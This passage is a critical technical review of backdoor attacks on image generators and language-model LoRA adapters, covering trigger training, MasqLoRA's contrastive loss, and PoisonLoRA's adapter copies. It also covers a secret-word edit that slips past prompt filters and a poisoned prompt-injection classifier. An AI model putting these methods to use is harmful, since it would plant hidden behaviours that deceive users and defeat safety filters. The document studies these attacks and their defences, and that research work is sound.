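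Their pictures fit this account. When they used "beautiful car" as a DreamBooth trigger, the images generated for "beautiful" and "car" separately also changed, and they judged such a phrase unsuitable. With "[V] car", most of the change seemed limited to the rare string "[V]".

### Success rates

Huang and colleagues ran both methods with Hugging Face's training programs, using default settings, the same Stable Diffusion model and one V100 GPU. They took the example photographs from the collection published with DreamBooth. After each training run, they generated 100 images with the trigger and used CLIP to classify each image as closer to the trigger's ordinary class or to the target's class.

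| Target | Textual inversion, "[V] car" | Textual inversion, "[V] fridge" | DreamBooth, "[V] car" | DreamBooth, "[V] fridge" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backpack | 99% | 100% | 85% | 89% |
| Can | 99% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Clock | 100% | 100% | 74% | 98% |
| Berry bowl | 99% | 100% | 44% | 100% |
| Dog | 100% | 100% | 77% | 100% |

They then extended the test to 15 targets. Textual inversion's lowest success rate was 93%, and its average over the 30 combinations of trigger and target was 99.3%, the paper's headline figure. On success rate alone, DreamBooth was not far behind, averaging 92% over the same combinations, with 85% for "[V] car" and 99% for "[V] fridge".

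CLIP counted any dog as a success, so these rates do not show that the attack produces one particular object. CLIP also assigned every picture to one of two classes, even if the picture was unrecognizable. Both triggers contain "[V]", which an unsuspecting user is unlikely to type, and the evidence for natural phrases such as "beautiful car" is a few published pictures. The choice of trigger matters little for textual inversion, where the spelling plays no part in training, but DreamBooth would probably have done worse with natural phrases.

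Huang and colleagues compare the 99.3% with 69.4% for BadT2I, an earlier attack that retrains the generator on hundreds of image-text pairs. They do not describe running BadT2I under the same conditions, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The difference in the number of images is clearer, since their attack needs only four to six.

### Mixing target images with ordinary ones

In another experiment, Huang and colleagues trained on six images each time but varied how many showed the target dog. The clean model generated the rest, which for "[V] car" were ordinary pictures of cars.

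| Method and trigger | 2 dog images | 3 dog images | 4 dog images | 5 dog images | 6 dog images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textual inversion, "[V] car" | 1% | 75% | 73% | 98% | 100% |
| Textual inversion, "[V] fridge" | 2% | 49% | 77% | 99% | 100% |
| DreamBooth, "[V] car" | 2% | 0% | 3% | 15% | 77% |
| DreamBooth, "[V] fridge" | 1% | 60% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With one dog image, "[V] car" succeeded 1% of the time in textual inversion and never in DreamBooth. The attack therefore needs target images to make up at least half of the set, and sometimes nearly all of it. In DreamBooth, replacing one of the six dog images with a car image reduced the success rate of "[V] car" from 77% to 15%. Car images support a meaning that the network already has, so a single one can apparently outweigh several dog images.

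Slipping one bad picture into an honest creator's small training set would thus achieve very little. Jang and colleagues' logo triggers worked with a much smaller share of poisoned images because the trigger phrase appeared only in those images' captions. Here all six images share one caption, so training pulls the same words toward both cars and dogs.

Huang and colleagues also say the attack is possible with a single image. This experiment does not test that claim, because every training set contained six images. A set of one dog photograph might work much better than a set of one dog and five cars, because it has no car pictures to compete with the dog.

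### Damage to ordinary prompts

Huang and colleagues next checked whether the modified models could still draw ordinary things. For ten models made with each method, they generated 100 images per class from prompts such as "a photo of backpack" and classified the images with CLIP. They left out each model's own target class.

| Ordinary class | Clean model | Textual inversion, average | DreamBooth, average |
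|---|---|---|---|
| Backpack | 98% | 99% | 9% |
| Bowl | 100% | 99% | 21% |
| Can | 96% | 99% | 42% |
| Clock | 100% | 100% | 41% |
| Dog | 100% | 100% | 43% |
| Car | 100% | 99% | 21% |
| Fridge | 94% | 99% | 6% |

The small differences between the clean model and textual inversion are probably due to chance, since both use the same weights for these prompts. The DreamBooth models had largely stopped working. Their average FID was between 67 and 95, depending on the class, while the clean model's was between 6 and 18. FID is unreliable when computed on only 100 images, but a gap this large agrees with the classification results.

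The damage extended beyond the words in the trigger. A model that tied "[V] car" to a clock produced no recognizable fridges in 100 attempts. The model that tied "[V] fridge" to a dog produced no recognizable backpacks, bowls, cans or fridges, although its attack success rate was 100%.

That second model may not contain a backdoor. If it had drawn dogs for every prompt, it would also have scored 100% on the trigger without its behaviour depending on it. Huang and colleagues do not report what the failed pictures showed, so the false activation rate is unknown, which makes the high DreamBooth success rates hard to interpret.

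The table also conflicts with the paper's conclusion, drawn from sample pictures, that binding "[V] car" to a dog with DreamBooth leaves the ordinary meaning of "car" intact. In the table, a model with the same trigger and a dog as its target drew a recognizable car only 15% of the time. The pictures may come from a different training run, but the table is better evidence because it covers many more images.

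### The role of prior preservation

DreamBooth's prior-preservation loss is designed to limit this kind of damage, but Huang and colleagues never mention it. It is off by default in Hugging Face's DreamBooth program, and they used the default settings, so they probably trained without it. If so, their comparison with textual inversion is somewhat unfair to DreamBooth, because it omits the standard remedy for DreamBooth's best-known weakness.

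There is some evidence on what happens with the loss switched on. Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *BackdoorDM*, compared nine backdoor attacks on image generators and reran both versions of this one on Stable Diffusion 1.5. They bound "[V] dog" to cats using six images, and included prior preservation in the DreamBooth version. Damage to ordinary prompts remained:

| Measure on prompts without the trigger | Textual inversion | DreamBooth |
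|---|---|---|
| Prompt details present, judged by GPT-4o | 84.3% | 70.9% |
| FID | 18.4 | 38.3 |
| LPIPS distance from the clean model's images | 0.0055 | 0.588 |

The LPIPS distance supports the claim that textual inversion does not change the output for ordinary prompts. Given the same prompt and noise, the modified model produced almost exactly the same image as the clean model, and numerical variation between runs could explain the remaining difference.

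The DreamBooth figures do not show whether prior preservation works in this attack. Lin and colleagues list a learning rate 100 times as high as the one Huang and colleagues used, and almost seven times as many training steps. Either difference alone could cause severe damage. Lin and colleagues also used only 12 class pictures for the prior-preservation loss, far fewer than Ruiz and colleagues used.

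The loss would probably have helped only partly. With the trigger "[V] car", its class pictures would all show cars, so they would do little to protect bowls or backpacks. They might also weaken the attack by reinforcing the original meaning of "car", much as the car pictures did in the mixing experiment. Neither paper repeats the original DreamBooth settings with the loss included, so its absence remains a plausible explanation for some of the damage.

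### Getting the changed vocabulary to the victim

The new-token attack works better in these tests, but the attacker must also persuade the victim to load a changed vocabulary. "Beautiful car" is a single token only in that vocabulary. A program with the original vocabulary splits the phrase into "beautiful" and "car", never looks up the new vector, and draws a car.

One way to do this is to upload a complete model folder that includes the tokenizer's files, a common format on Hugging Face. Many other checkpoints are single files of weights, and the program that opens them supplies the standard vocabulary, which would disable the trigger. Another way is to share a textual inversion file, which adds its placeholder to the vocabulary when a user loads it. But the file stores the placeholder's name as readable text, so someone who opens a file advertised as a watercolour style can see the trigger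 if it contains an entry called "beautiful car".

Huang and colleagues nevertheless consider these tokens difficult to find. They suggest testing the new entries in the vocabulary, but object that victims do not know which entries are new and that there are tens of thousands to check. This is true only if the victim has nothing to compare the vocabulary with. The original vocabularies of Stable Diffusion models are public, and Huang and colleagues themselves explain that training places the new token after the last original one. A short program can list the additions:

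added entries = entries in the downloaded vocabulary − entries in the original vocabulary

For a model based on Stable Diffusion 1.5, even the token count can reveal an addition, because one new token raises it from 49,408 to 49,409. Comparing the vocabulary with the base model's is quick and requires no images, and it would have exposed every new-token trigger in the paper.

Every harmless textual inversion also adds an entry, so an added entry does not prove an attack. However, honest creators normally invent a string that nobody uses, because a token called "beautiful car" would spoil other people's prompts. A user can also check each added entry by generating a few images with it, which is practical for ten entries but not for 49,408.

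The comparison requires the right original, which may be hard to identify for a checkpoint merged from many sources. Someone who controls the whole text encoder could also overwrite the vector of an existing word, which leaves the list of entries unchanged. Comparing the vectors would reveal this if the model's creator had otherwise left the text encoder alone. If the creator retrained the text encoder, as many do, the retraining may have changed all the vectors slightly, which makes a planted change harder to pick out.

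Comparing vocabularies can't reveal a DreamBooth backdoor, because DreamBooth doesn't change the vocabulary. Comparing weights shows only that someone has retrained the network, which is true of every DreamBooth model. However, anyone who prompted one of Huang and colleagues' DreamBooth models for a fridge would quickly notice that something was wrong.

Huang and colleagues also doubt that users who can only type prompts and look at the results can find the trigger, because they cannot try every possible phrase. Such users may still be able to avoid the trigger without finding it. Lin and colleagues tested a defence that replaces words in each prompt with synonyms before the model receives it. This reduced the success rate of the textual inversion attack from 88.7% to 40.0%, as expected for a trigger that depends on exact wording, and had almost no effect on how well the model followed ordinary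 prompts.

### Later reruns

Several groups have since rerun the attack, mostly as a baseline for their own attacks, and all report success rates below 99.3%, though they did not all test the same thing.

The textual inversion test by Lin and colleagues is the closest to the original, with the same learning rate, number of steps and batch size. It succeeded in 88.7% of images when GPT-4o judged whether they contained a cat. Changing only the judge, to an image classifier with a fixed list of labels, lowered the rate by 12 percentage points to 76.3%. Lin and colleagues also used more varied prompts than "a photo of a [V] car", which may explain some of the remaining gap.

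They measured whether the rest of the prompt survives when the trigger is present, which the original study did not. If the prompt asks for a dog on a sofa, for example, the picture should still contain a sofa. Textual inversion kept only 30.3% of these other details, compared with 60.2% for DreamBooth. The learned vector apparently tends to dominate the whole picture, so a user may lose the scene they described as well as the dog. Lin and colleagues conclude that textual inversion is much better than DreamBooth at both producing the target and preserving normal behaviour, but it is clearly worse on this measure.

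Their DreamBooth version succeeded in 51.3% of images according to GPT-4o and 43.3% according to the classifier. It was trained far more aggressively than the original attack, so it is a weak test of that attack. On Stable Diffusion 2.0 the rate was only 4.4%. They also report 67.7% for textual inversion on that model, but this figure and the one beside it match those of an unrelated attack in the same table, so it may be a copying error and is best disregarded.

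*When LoRA Betrays* (Lyu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports 82.5% for a baseline called only "Personalization". The experiment used Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the natural phrase "cool car", with a cat, a dog and a plane as targets. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged 5,000 images for each target. The baseline was probably DreamBooth, because the paper lists 860 million modified weights, the size of the whole denoising network. The CLIP score on ordinary car prompts also fell from 33.1 to 27.4, which textual inversion could hardly have caused. The result should therefore be compared with the original DreamBooth average of 85% for "[V] car", which is close to it.

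*LoRango* (2026) reports 89.6% for a baseline with the same name on SDXL, with Gemini 2.5 Pro judging 3,000 images. The paper does not specify which version of the attack it tested, and its stated weight count of 768 million matches neither a full SDXL network nor a single embedding. The CLIP score on ordinary prompts fell from 34.3 to 31.2, which again suggests that network weights were changed. The result suggests that some form of the attack works on a larger base model, but it does not test the 99.3% figure.

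Chen and colleagues report the lowest rates, for a baseline called LegacyBA that appears to be the existing-token attack adapted to LoRA. It succeeded in 0% to 3.2% of images when the targets were phishing links, brand logos, sexual images and bloody images. The 3.2% was for the logo, which also appeared in 4% of images from unpoisoned adapters, so the baseline had no measurable effect.

| Test | Method | Base model | Judge | Attack success rate |
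|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Textual inversion | Stable Diffusion | CLIP, choosing between two classes | 99.3% |
| Huang and colleagues | DreamBooth | Stable Diffusion | CLIP, choosing between two classes | 92% |
| Lin and colleagues | Textual inversion | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Classifier / GPT-4o | 76.3% / 88.7% |
| Lin and colleagues | DreamBooth | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Classifier / GPT-4o | 43.3% / 51.3% |
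| Lyu and colleagues | Probably DreamBooth | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.5% |
| *LoRango* | Not specified | SDXL | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89.6% |
| Chen and colleagues | Apparently a LoRA version | DreamShaper, a Stable Diffusion 1.5 variant | GPT-4o, with human checks | 0–3.2% |

Chen and colleagues set a much harder task than the original attack faced, so the near-zero results do not show that the original attack fails. Their adapters had to keep an advertised style while learning a hidden behaviour, and only 20% of the 50 training images were poisoned. Huang and colleagues used only target images in their main tests, and the model had nothing else to learn. When they used only two target images out of six, their success rates were no higher than 2%. Chen and colleagues attribute the failure of the LoRA baselines to the difficulty of learning a benign and a malicious task together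 from examples alone.

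## Training a LoRA adapter to hide a second behaviour

A backdoored LoRA adapter is a small file that the victim adds to a clean copy of the base model, so the base model would still match its developer's original. An ordinary adapter also doesn't change the vocabulary. Checking for added tokens, which exposes a new-token attack, therefore finds nothing, and the attacker has to make the trigger from words already in the vocabulary.

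The adapter must also do its advertised job, such as drawing a particular sports car, well enough that people don't delete it. The same low-rank correction has to produce both that and the hidden behaviour. The attacker also gives up some control, since unloading the adapter removes the backdoor.

Lyu and colleagues designed MasqLoRA (short for Masquerade-LoRA), an attack for this situation, and presented it at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2026. In their main example, the adapter teaches the model to draw a certain kind of car for the word "car" and a cat for the phrase "cool car".

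### Why simple poisoning failed

The obvious method is to train an adapter as usual on a mix of pictures of the car, captioned "car", and pictures of cats, captioned "cool car". Lyu and colleagues tried this with 30% poisoned pictures, but the target appeared in only 5.4% of triggered images on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 4.9% on SDXL. Chen and colleagues tested a similar baseline that also failed, which suggests that the problem is not specific to one training set.

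Lyu and colleagues blame what they call semantic conflict. "Car" and "cool car" have similar embeddings, so what the adapter learns about one phrase also affects the other, and the car and cat pictures pull the weights in opposite directions. The researchers add that the low rank makes this worse, and compare a low-rank update to a low-pass filter, which passes slow changes in a signal and blocks abrupt ones. On this view, an adapter can easily learn a gradual change across related prompts but struggles to learn a sudden jump between two similar ones.

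The filter is only an analogy. Lyu and colleagues measured the simple poisoned adapter's low success rate, the large improvement from a loss that separates the two phrases, and the fall in similarity between the phrases in the finished adapter. These results support the part of the explanation about similar words but provide little evidence about rank. They did not measure the conflicting gradients or retrain the simple adapter at a higher rank to see whether it would then work.

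Similar words interfere for the same reason as in DreamBooth, where training on one text vector τ also changes the key of any overlapping vector τ′. In a LoRA adapter, B starts at zero, so the first step changes only B. Leaving out the constant scale, the key of τ′ then changes by

−η·(Aτ·Aτ′)·g

where η is the learning rate and g the gradient, as before. A reduces each text vector from 768 numbers to r numbers, and at this point the adapter can tell the two phrases apart only as far as those r numbers differ. If the reduced vectors have length 1 and an overlap of 0.9, a step that moves "cool car" toward a cat moves "car" 90% as far in the same direction. The next ordinary picture of a car then pulls both of them back.

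A low rank leaves fewer directions in which the phrases can differ, but in principle one is enough. MasqLoRA reached almost 100% at a rank that Lyu and colleagues call typical. A small adapter can therefore hold this backdoor, so the difficulty must be in learning it through ordinary training.

Separate evidence suggests that rank matters for training. In *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned BERT-large, a language model, on six two-way classification tasks. To plant a backdoor, they appended a string of symbols to some training texts and changed the labels. LoRA resisted the backdoor better than full fine-tuning, by up to 30% on some tasks, though the two were about equal on one. Resistance fell as they raised the rank from 4 to 512.

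Liang and colleagues explain this with the same kind of overlap. To plant a backdoor without disturbing normal behaviour, an attacker needs clean and triggered examples to change the model in nearly independent ways, and a low-rank adapter allows fewer such changes. Their theory assumes infinitely wide networks, and they did not test image generators.

### An earlier adapter with a text trigger

The best test of the explanation in image generators comes from an older attack. In *VillanDiffusion*, Chou, Chen and Ho (2023) planted a backdoor in Stable Diffusion 1.4 by training a rank-4 adapter without any special loss to separate the phrases. They paired each caption with its own picture, then appended the trigger to the same caption and paired it with one fixed target picture. The text encoder stayed frozen. They ran the experiment on 833 captioned Pokémon pictures and on a larger set of captioned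 celebrity faces.

| Training set | Trigger | Target picture | Target appears with trigger | Target appears without trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pokémon | A made-up string | Cat | 99.6% | 13.3% |
| Pokémon | "anonymous" | Cat | 22.9% | 17.7% |
| Pokémon | "anonymous" | Hacker | 88.4% | 77.9% |
| Faces | "anonymous" | Hacker | 80.9% | 2.0% |
| Faces | "anonymous" | Cat | 4.1% | 6.0% |
| Faces | "spying" | Cat | 99.9% | 7.5% |

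Chou and colleagues counted the target as present if an image's pixels were close enough to those of the target picture. Some ordinary images may pass this test by chance, so the last column may overstate the false activation rate.

Adding "anonymous" to a Pokémon caption changes its embedding very little, and the model trained with the hacker as its target drew him almost as often without the trigger as with it. The word changes the embeddings of the face captions more, and there the same trigger and target worked largely as intended. Chou and colleagues conclude that the denoising network can't distinguish clean captions from triggered ones when a frozen text encoder gives them nearly the same embedding.

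This agrees with Lyu and colleagues on similar words, but similarity can't be the only cause. When the target was a cat, "anonymous" also failed on the faces, but "spying" succeeded. The results also show that a rank-4 adapter can carry a backdoor. However, the task was easier than MasqLoRA's in one respect, because the adapter had to memorize only one target picture. Chou and colleagues also trained for much longer than is usual in personalization.

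Lyu and colleagues overstate MasqLoRA's novelty in the abstract on the conference website, which calls it the first backdoor attack to use LoRA for text-to-image models. They could more easily defend the claim that theirs was the first systematic study of a shareable adapter with a natural trigger close to its advertised subject.

### Two changes to the loss

MasqLoRA trains adapter weights in both the text encoder and the denoising network, which Lyu and colleagues say is common among people who share adapters. Training the text encoder lets an attacker change the trigger's meaning before it reaches the denoising network. If "cool" in "cool car" gets nearly the same embedding as "cat", the denoising network can draw a cat much as it did before, and doesn't need to learn two different responses to similar inputs.

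They do this with a contrastive loss, which rewards similarity to one thing and dissimilarity to another:

L_con = (1 − s_p)² + (1 + s_n)²

Here s_p is the cosine similarity between the trigger's embedding, with the adapter active, and the base model's embedding of the target word, while s_n is the cosine similarity between the same trigger embedding and the base model's embedding of the benign word. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and −1 for opposite ones. SDXL has two text encoders, so the program averages the similarities from both.

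Suppose the trigger starts with a similarity of 0.3 to "cat" and 0.9 to "car". The loss is

(1 − 0.3)² + (1 + 0.9)² = 0.49 + 3.61 = 4.10

After some training, the similarities might be 0.95 and 0.3:

(1 − 0.95)² + (1 + 0.3)² = 0.0025 + 1.69 ≈ 1.69

Almost all the remaining loss comes from the second term, which keeps pushing the trigger away from "car" even after it has practically reached "cat". If "cat" and "car" have a similarity of 0.3, a trigger identical to "cat" still has a loss of 1.69, and moving it slightly past "cat", away from "car", lowers the loss. The formula therefore does not quite make the trigger a synonym of the target, although Lyu and colleagues describe it as one. The ordinary training loss probably keeps the trigger near "cat", because the phrase still has to produce good pictures of cats.

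Both reference embeddings come from the unmodified base model and stay fixed throughout training. The contrastive loss therefore does not help preserve the meaning of "car" in the adapted text encoder, and only the ordinary car pictures do.

The second change gives poisoned pictures more weight at the noisy steps. Lyu and colleagues multiply the usual squared error for a poisoned picture by

w(t) = 1 + α·t/T

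where T is the total number of steps, t is the current one and α sets the strength of the effect. Generation runs from t = T, which is almost pure noise, down to the finished picture, so a large t means an early stage. If α were 1, an error at the noisiest step would count twice as much as one at the end. Ordinary pictures always have a weight of 1.

The early denoising steps mostly settle the large shapes in a picture, and the later ones fill in detail. Once the early steps have formed a car, later steps are unlikely to turn it into a cat. The full loss for a poisoned picture is the weighted error plus λ·L_con, where λ sets the strength of the contrastive term L_con. Benign pictures use only the normal error.

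### Results with objects

Lyu and colleagues used the same targets (a cat, a dog and a plane) and the same judge as in their test of the mismatched-image attack. For each target, they generated 5,000 images from "a photo of a cool car" and another 5,000 from "a photo of a car". The table gives averages over the three targets. FID and LPIPS compare the poisoned adapters with a benign one, which is a stricter test than comparing them with the base model.

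| Adapter | Attack success rate | CLIP score, "a photo of a car" | FID | LPIPS | Adapter weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign, SD 1.5 | 0% | 32.36 | – | – | 11 million |
| Simple poisoning, SD 1.5 | 5.4% | 32.26 | 15.54 | 0.117 | 15 million |
| MasqLoRA, SD 1.5 | 99.8% | 31.42 | 15.97 | 0.118 | 28 million |
| Benign, SDXL | 0% | 32.61 | – | – | 140 million |
| Simple poisoning, SDXL | 4.9% | 32.31 | 15.49 | 0.114 | 180 million |
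| MasqLoRA, SDXL | 99.6% | 32.01 | 15.79 | 0.117 | 210 million |

Someone who compared ordinary pictures of cars would find little evidence of the backdoor in the LPIPS figures. Two adapters from separate training runs will differ somewhat in any case, and the simple poisoned adapter, whose backdoor hardly works, is about as far from the benign one as MasqLoRA is.

All 15,000 triggered images on each base model came from one sentence, so the success rate is very precise for that sentence but may not hold for other prompts, such as "a cool red car at night".

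Lyu and colleagues also don't report a false activation rate, meaning how often "a photo of a car" produces a cat. The CLIP scores allow only a rough estimate. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, triggered images were 1.43 times as similar to a description of the target as to a description of a car, so a picture of a cat would probably score about 22 for the car prompt. If stray cats caused the whole drop from 32.36 to 31.42, they would make up about 9% of the pictures, and users would discover the backdoor within minutes. But a slight general loss of quality could explain the drop just as well, without any cats. Lyu and colleagues don't test related phrases such as "cool bike" or "nice car" either.

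The comparison with simple poisoning has a smaller flaw. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the MasqLoRA adapter has almost twice as many weights as the simple poisoned one, which could account for some of its advantage. Lyu and colleagues do not explain why it is larger. Size is unlikely to be the main reason, because on SDXL the adapters differ in size by only 17% and the gap in success is just as large.

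MasqLoRA's main advantage over older attacks is how it reaches the victim. EvilEdit, which edits base-model weights directly, succeeded 98.3% of the time in the same test on Stable Diffusion 1.5, but the victim has to download the altered model.

### What each part contributes

Lyu and colleagues then varied one part of the method at a time on Stable Diffusion 1.5. These ablations are stronger evidence for the contrastive loss than the comparison with the smaller adapter is. With λ at zero, the success rate was low even though the rest of the method was unchanged. It rose steeply as they increased λ and then levelled off.

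Increasing λ further made the ordinary word "car" produce cats as well. This side effect would be expected, because the loss moves the trigger but does nothing to keep "car" in place. An attacker therefore cannot keep raising λ to make sure the backdoor works, because cats appearing in response to "car" would reveal it.

The extra weight on noisy steps mattered less. It mainly made the target clearer in triggered images, which indirectly raised the success rate, but too much weight lowered both the success rate and image quality. With longer training, the success rate stopped rising first. FID kept improving for a little longer, then got worse as the adapter overfitted its few training images.

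They also tried several combinations of rank for the text encoder and the denoising network, and chose a moderate one that gave nearly perfect success and the lowest FID. All these adapters used the contrastive loss, so the test doesn't show whether simple poisoning would succeed at a higher rank. Training with simple poisoning at higher ranks would be the most direct check of the low-pass analogy.

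### Style adapters and several adapters at once

The attack was weaker when the adapter offered an artistic style. Lyu and colleagues trained adapters for six styles, including oil painting and pixel art, to produce one of six kinds of unsafe image when the prompt also contained "high-quality". Success rates ranged from 75.1% to 88.1% and averaged 81.3% over the 36 combinations of style and image type.

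The paper doesn't explain the difference from the object adapters. A broad category of unsafe images may be a less definite target than a cat, with no single embedding for the trigger to copy. The adapter must also keep its style while the content changes.

It is hard to judge how well these adapters reproduce their advertised styles, because Lyu and colleagues give no scores for benign adapters of the same styles. They say the styles did not noticeably suffer, and report CLIP scores between 28.60 and 31.57 on ordinary prompts. The phrase "high-quality" is also too common in prompts to keep a backdoor hidden, because users would notice unsafe pictures far sooner than the logos that Jang and colleagues tied to a similar phrase.

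Lyu and colleagues also measured what happens when a user stacks up to four adapters.

| Number of MasqLoRA adapters | Object: success rate | Object: CLIP score | Style: success rate | Style: CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.8% | 31.22 | 81.4% | 30.6 |
| 2 | 96.8% | 31.1 | 77.2% | 27.3 |
| 3 | 94.5% | 30.8 | 68.7% | 25.9 |
| 4 | 91.6% | 27.3 | 65.5% | 23.4 |

The object backdoors still worked well when adapters were stacked. Stacking did more harm to images from ordinary prompts, especially with styles, where two adapters were enough to lower the CLIP score by more than three points. A user who got such poor images would probably remove an adapter or lower its scale factor, which might also weaken the backdoor.

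The adapters in this test all came from MasqLoRA. The table doesn't cover a more common case, one backdoored adapter among several harmless ones. It also doesn't cover adapters merged into a new file, only those that a user loads side by side.

### Reruns on other base models

*LoRango* provides the only independent check of MasqLoRA, which it reran as a comparison for a different attack. On SDXL, the rerun succeeded in 90.3% of 3,000 images, compared with the 99.6% that Lyu and colleagues reported. Both groups used Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, so the choice of judge does not explain the gap. Different prompts or targets may explain it, or the *LoRango* group may have tuned MasqLoRA less carefully because it was mainly interested in its own method.

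In that row, the rerun's CLIP score of 32.01 and its 210 million weights are identical to those in the original paper, so they may have been copied rather than measured again. The success rate differs, so it is probably a real result. It shows that the attack works on SDXL when people other than its inventors run it.

A second, much smaller test included newer models with transformer networks.

| Base model | Images | MasqLoRA success rate | Approximate 95% range |
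|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 20 | 90% | 68–99% |
| SD3 | 20 | 20% | 6–44% |
| FLUX.1-schnell | 20 | 25% | 9–49% |

With only 20 images per model, the rates are imprecise, but the drop from SDXL to the newer designs is too large to be chance. The attack as tested does not transfer well to those designs.

It is unclear whether a better version of the attack would work on SD3 and FLUX. Both use a large text encoder called T5 alongside the CLIP encoders of the older models. If the attack moves the trigger's embedding in one encoder, the denoising network may still receive the phrase's normal meaning from another. *LoRango* does not describe how it adapted the contrastive loss to these models, so the poor results could also reflect a hasty conversion. Both models can still carry hidden behaviour, since *LoRango*'s own attack, which needs two adapters, did much better on them.

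For now, the strong evidence for MasqLoRA is limited to Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL. Both still have large collections of adapters, but the 99.8% success rate Lyu and colleagues report may not hold for other image generators.

### Why simple poisoning works on language models

Adapters for language models don't seem to need a special loss. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) trained adapters for Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a small language model, to detect prompt injections (messages that try to make a model ignore its instructions). Lelle kept all 546 ordinary training examples and added malicious messages that began with a citation of an internet standard and were labelled "benign".

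With ten such examples, the attack's success rate was 1.7%, the same as for a clean adapter. With 20, the average success rate over three training runs was 72.8%. With 25, about 4% of the training set, every malicious test message that began with the citation passed as benign, and the adapter still classified 95.7% of ordinary messages correctly. A larger model learned the backdoor from fewer examples.

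Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA-as-an-Attack! Piercing LLM Safety Under The Share-and-Play Scenario*, had similar success with longer answers. They poisoned adapters for Llama-2-7B so that the model mentioned Amazon when asked about OpenAI. Poisoned examples equal to 1–2% of the ordinary training data produced such answers 85% of the time in a coding adapter and 92.5% in a mathematics adapter. Scores on coding and mathematics tests hardly changed.

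Lelle's training set contains the same malicious messages twice, with opposite labels, and the two copies differ only in the citation. Contradictory training examples therefore can't explain why the image adapters failed.

One likely reason for the difference is the size of the hidden task. Lelle's adapter only has to switch between two labels it already uses all the time, and Liu and colleagues' adapters only have to insert a name, while an image adapter has to replace the main subject of a picture over dozens of steps. Jang and colleagues' logo triggers fit this explanation, because a logo adds something to a picture without replacing its subject, and the triggers worked in image generators with ordinary training and only 5% poisoned pictures. But with only ten poisoned pictures, Chen and colleagues' baseline also failed with logos, so the size of the hidden task can't be the whole explanation.

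The triggers also differ in how distinctive they are. A citation of a technical standard resembles almost nothing else in the training data, whereas "cool car" shares its main word with the adapter's advertised subject. When Lelle used a longer trigger made of common English words, average success with 25 examples fell to 79.4%. This matches Chou and colleagues' experiments, where the triggers that changed the caption most tended to work best.

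A third possibility is that language-model adapters can store the two tasks in more separate sets of weights. When Liu and colleagues removed the mathematics adapter's weights from the feed-forward layers, Amazon's share of its answers fell from 92.5% to 35%, while its score on mathematics questions stayed about the same. The backdoor evidently depended on weights that the advertised task didn't need. Many image adapters change only attention layers, so both tasks have to share the same matrices. None of these studies tests whether adding other layers would make simple poisoning work in an image generator.

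Rank also matters for language models. With the same 25 examples, Lelle measured an average success rate of 52.8% at rank 8 and 100% at ranks 16 and 32, with almost no change in ordinary accuracy. Lyu and colleagues are therefore probably right that a low rank makes backdoors harder to learn, but rank 16, which was high enough in Lelle's experiment, is within the range they consider typical for image adapters.

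Simple poisoning also has a drawback in language models, because the backdoor tends to respond to more than its trigger. Lelle's 25-example adapter reacted to citations of other internet standards from the same series 92% of the time. On Llama 3.2 1B, the two adapters that learned the backdoor well instead reacted to the trigger's first word, "per". They responded to 84% and 90% of messages whose opening phrase began with those letters, including one that opened with nonsense. Chen, Sun and colleagues likewise describe frequent false activations as a weakness of existing methods, and report that their stealthier attack on language-model adapters reduces them by 50–70%.

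## Poisoned copies of popular adapters and what survives merging

A backdoored adapter does harm only if people download it, and they rarely leave downloaded adapters as they are. They adjust the adapters' strength, load them into other base models and merge them. Lyu and colleagues tested MasqLoRA with up to four stacked adapters, but not under the other conditions. Chen and colleagues designed the PoisonLoRA attack to survive these changes, and published it at the computer security conference CCS in November 2026.

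The attacker in PoisonLoRA also gives people a reason to download the file by copying a popular adapter, preferably one its creator charges for, and offering the copy for free.

### Why ordinary use might destroy a backdoor

Rescaling an adapter changes how far it pushes every prompt, with or without the trigger. Suppose the target appears once the push toward it exceeds 0.7, and at a scale factor of 1 the trigger produces a push of 1 and a related, harmless prompt a push of 0.5. Lowering the scale factor to 0.5 reduces the trigger's push to 0.5, so a user who turns the adapter down can disable the backdoor by accident. Raising it to 1.5 increases the harmless prompt's push to 0.75, so the target appears without the trigger, which can expose the backdoor.

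Using an adapter with a different base model changes the underlying weights from W to W + E, where E is the difference between the two models. The creator trained the adapter's correction to work with W, so it doesn't adjust for E. If the new model also has a retrained text encoder, the trigger maps to a different vector. However, many community models descend from the same original, so E may be small.

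Merging can weaken a backdoor through dilution or interference. If a program averages two adapters equally, each adapter's changes to the weights keep half their strength, as they would at a scale factor of 0.5. If the program adds both at full strength, neither is diluted, but the second adapter changes the same layers in different ways. A backdoor might survive dilution but not interference, or the reverse.

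### A copy trained to imitate the original

One form of PoisonLoRA, which Chen and colleagues call concept hijacking, ties a common trigger word to a brand or web link. The attacker uses the popular adapter to generate fewer than 20 clean pictures from captions that contain its activation word. A program then makes a poisoned copy of each picture by pasting in the logo or link and adding the trigger word to the caption.

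The attacker trains the copy on both sets with three losses. The first makes the copy imitate the original adapter on clean pictures:

L_imitate = E ‖ε̂_copy(zₜ, t, c) − ε̂_original(zₜ, t, c)‖²

The other two terms are the usual training loss, one computed on the poisoned pictures and their captions and the other on the clean pictures, where it stabilizes the imitation. The program minimizes a weighted sum of all three terms.

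The imitation loss (known as distillation) is the main difference from simple poisoning. In ordinary training, an adapter learns a style from a few finished pictures. Here, the copy learns to match the original adapter's noise estimate for every noisy picture, so it learns much more precisely how to behave when the trigger is absent.

### A copy edited to obey a secret word

The other form, task injection, makes a secret word act like a forbidden one, so that anyone who knows the secret word can get sexual or bloody pictures without typing anything a prompt filter would block. The attacker edits the popular adapter's corrections to W_K and W_V in the cross-attention layers, without training on any images.

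Let D be the original correction BA for one of these matrices and D′ the edited one. If u is the text vector of the secret word and f that of the forbidden word, the edit minimizes

‖(W + s·D′)u − (W + s·D)f‖²

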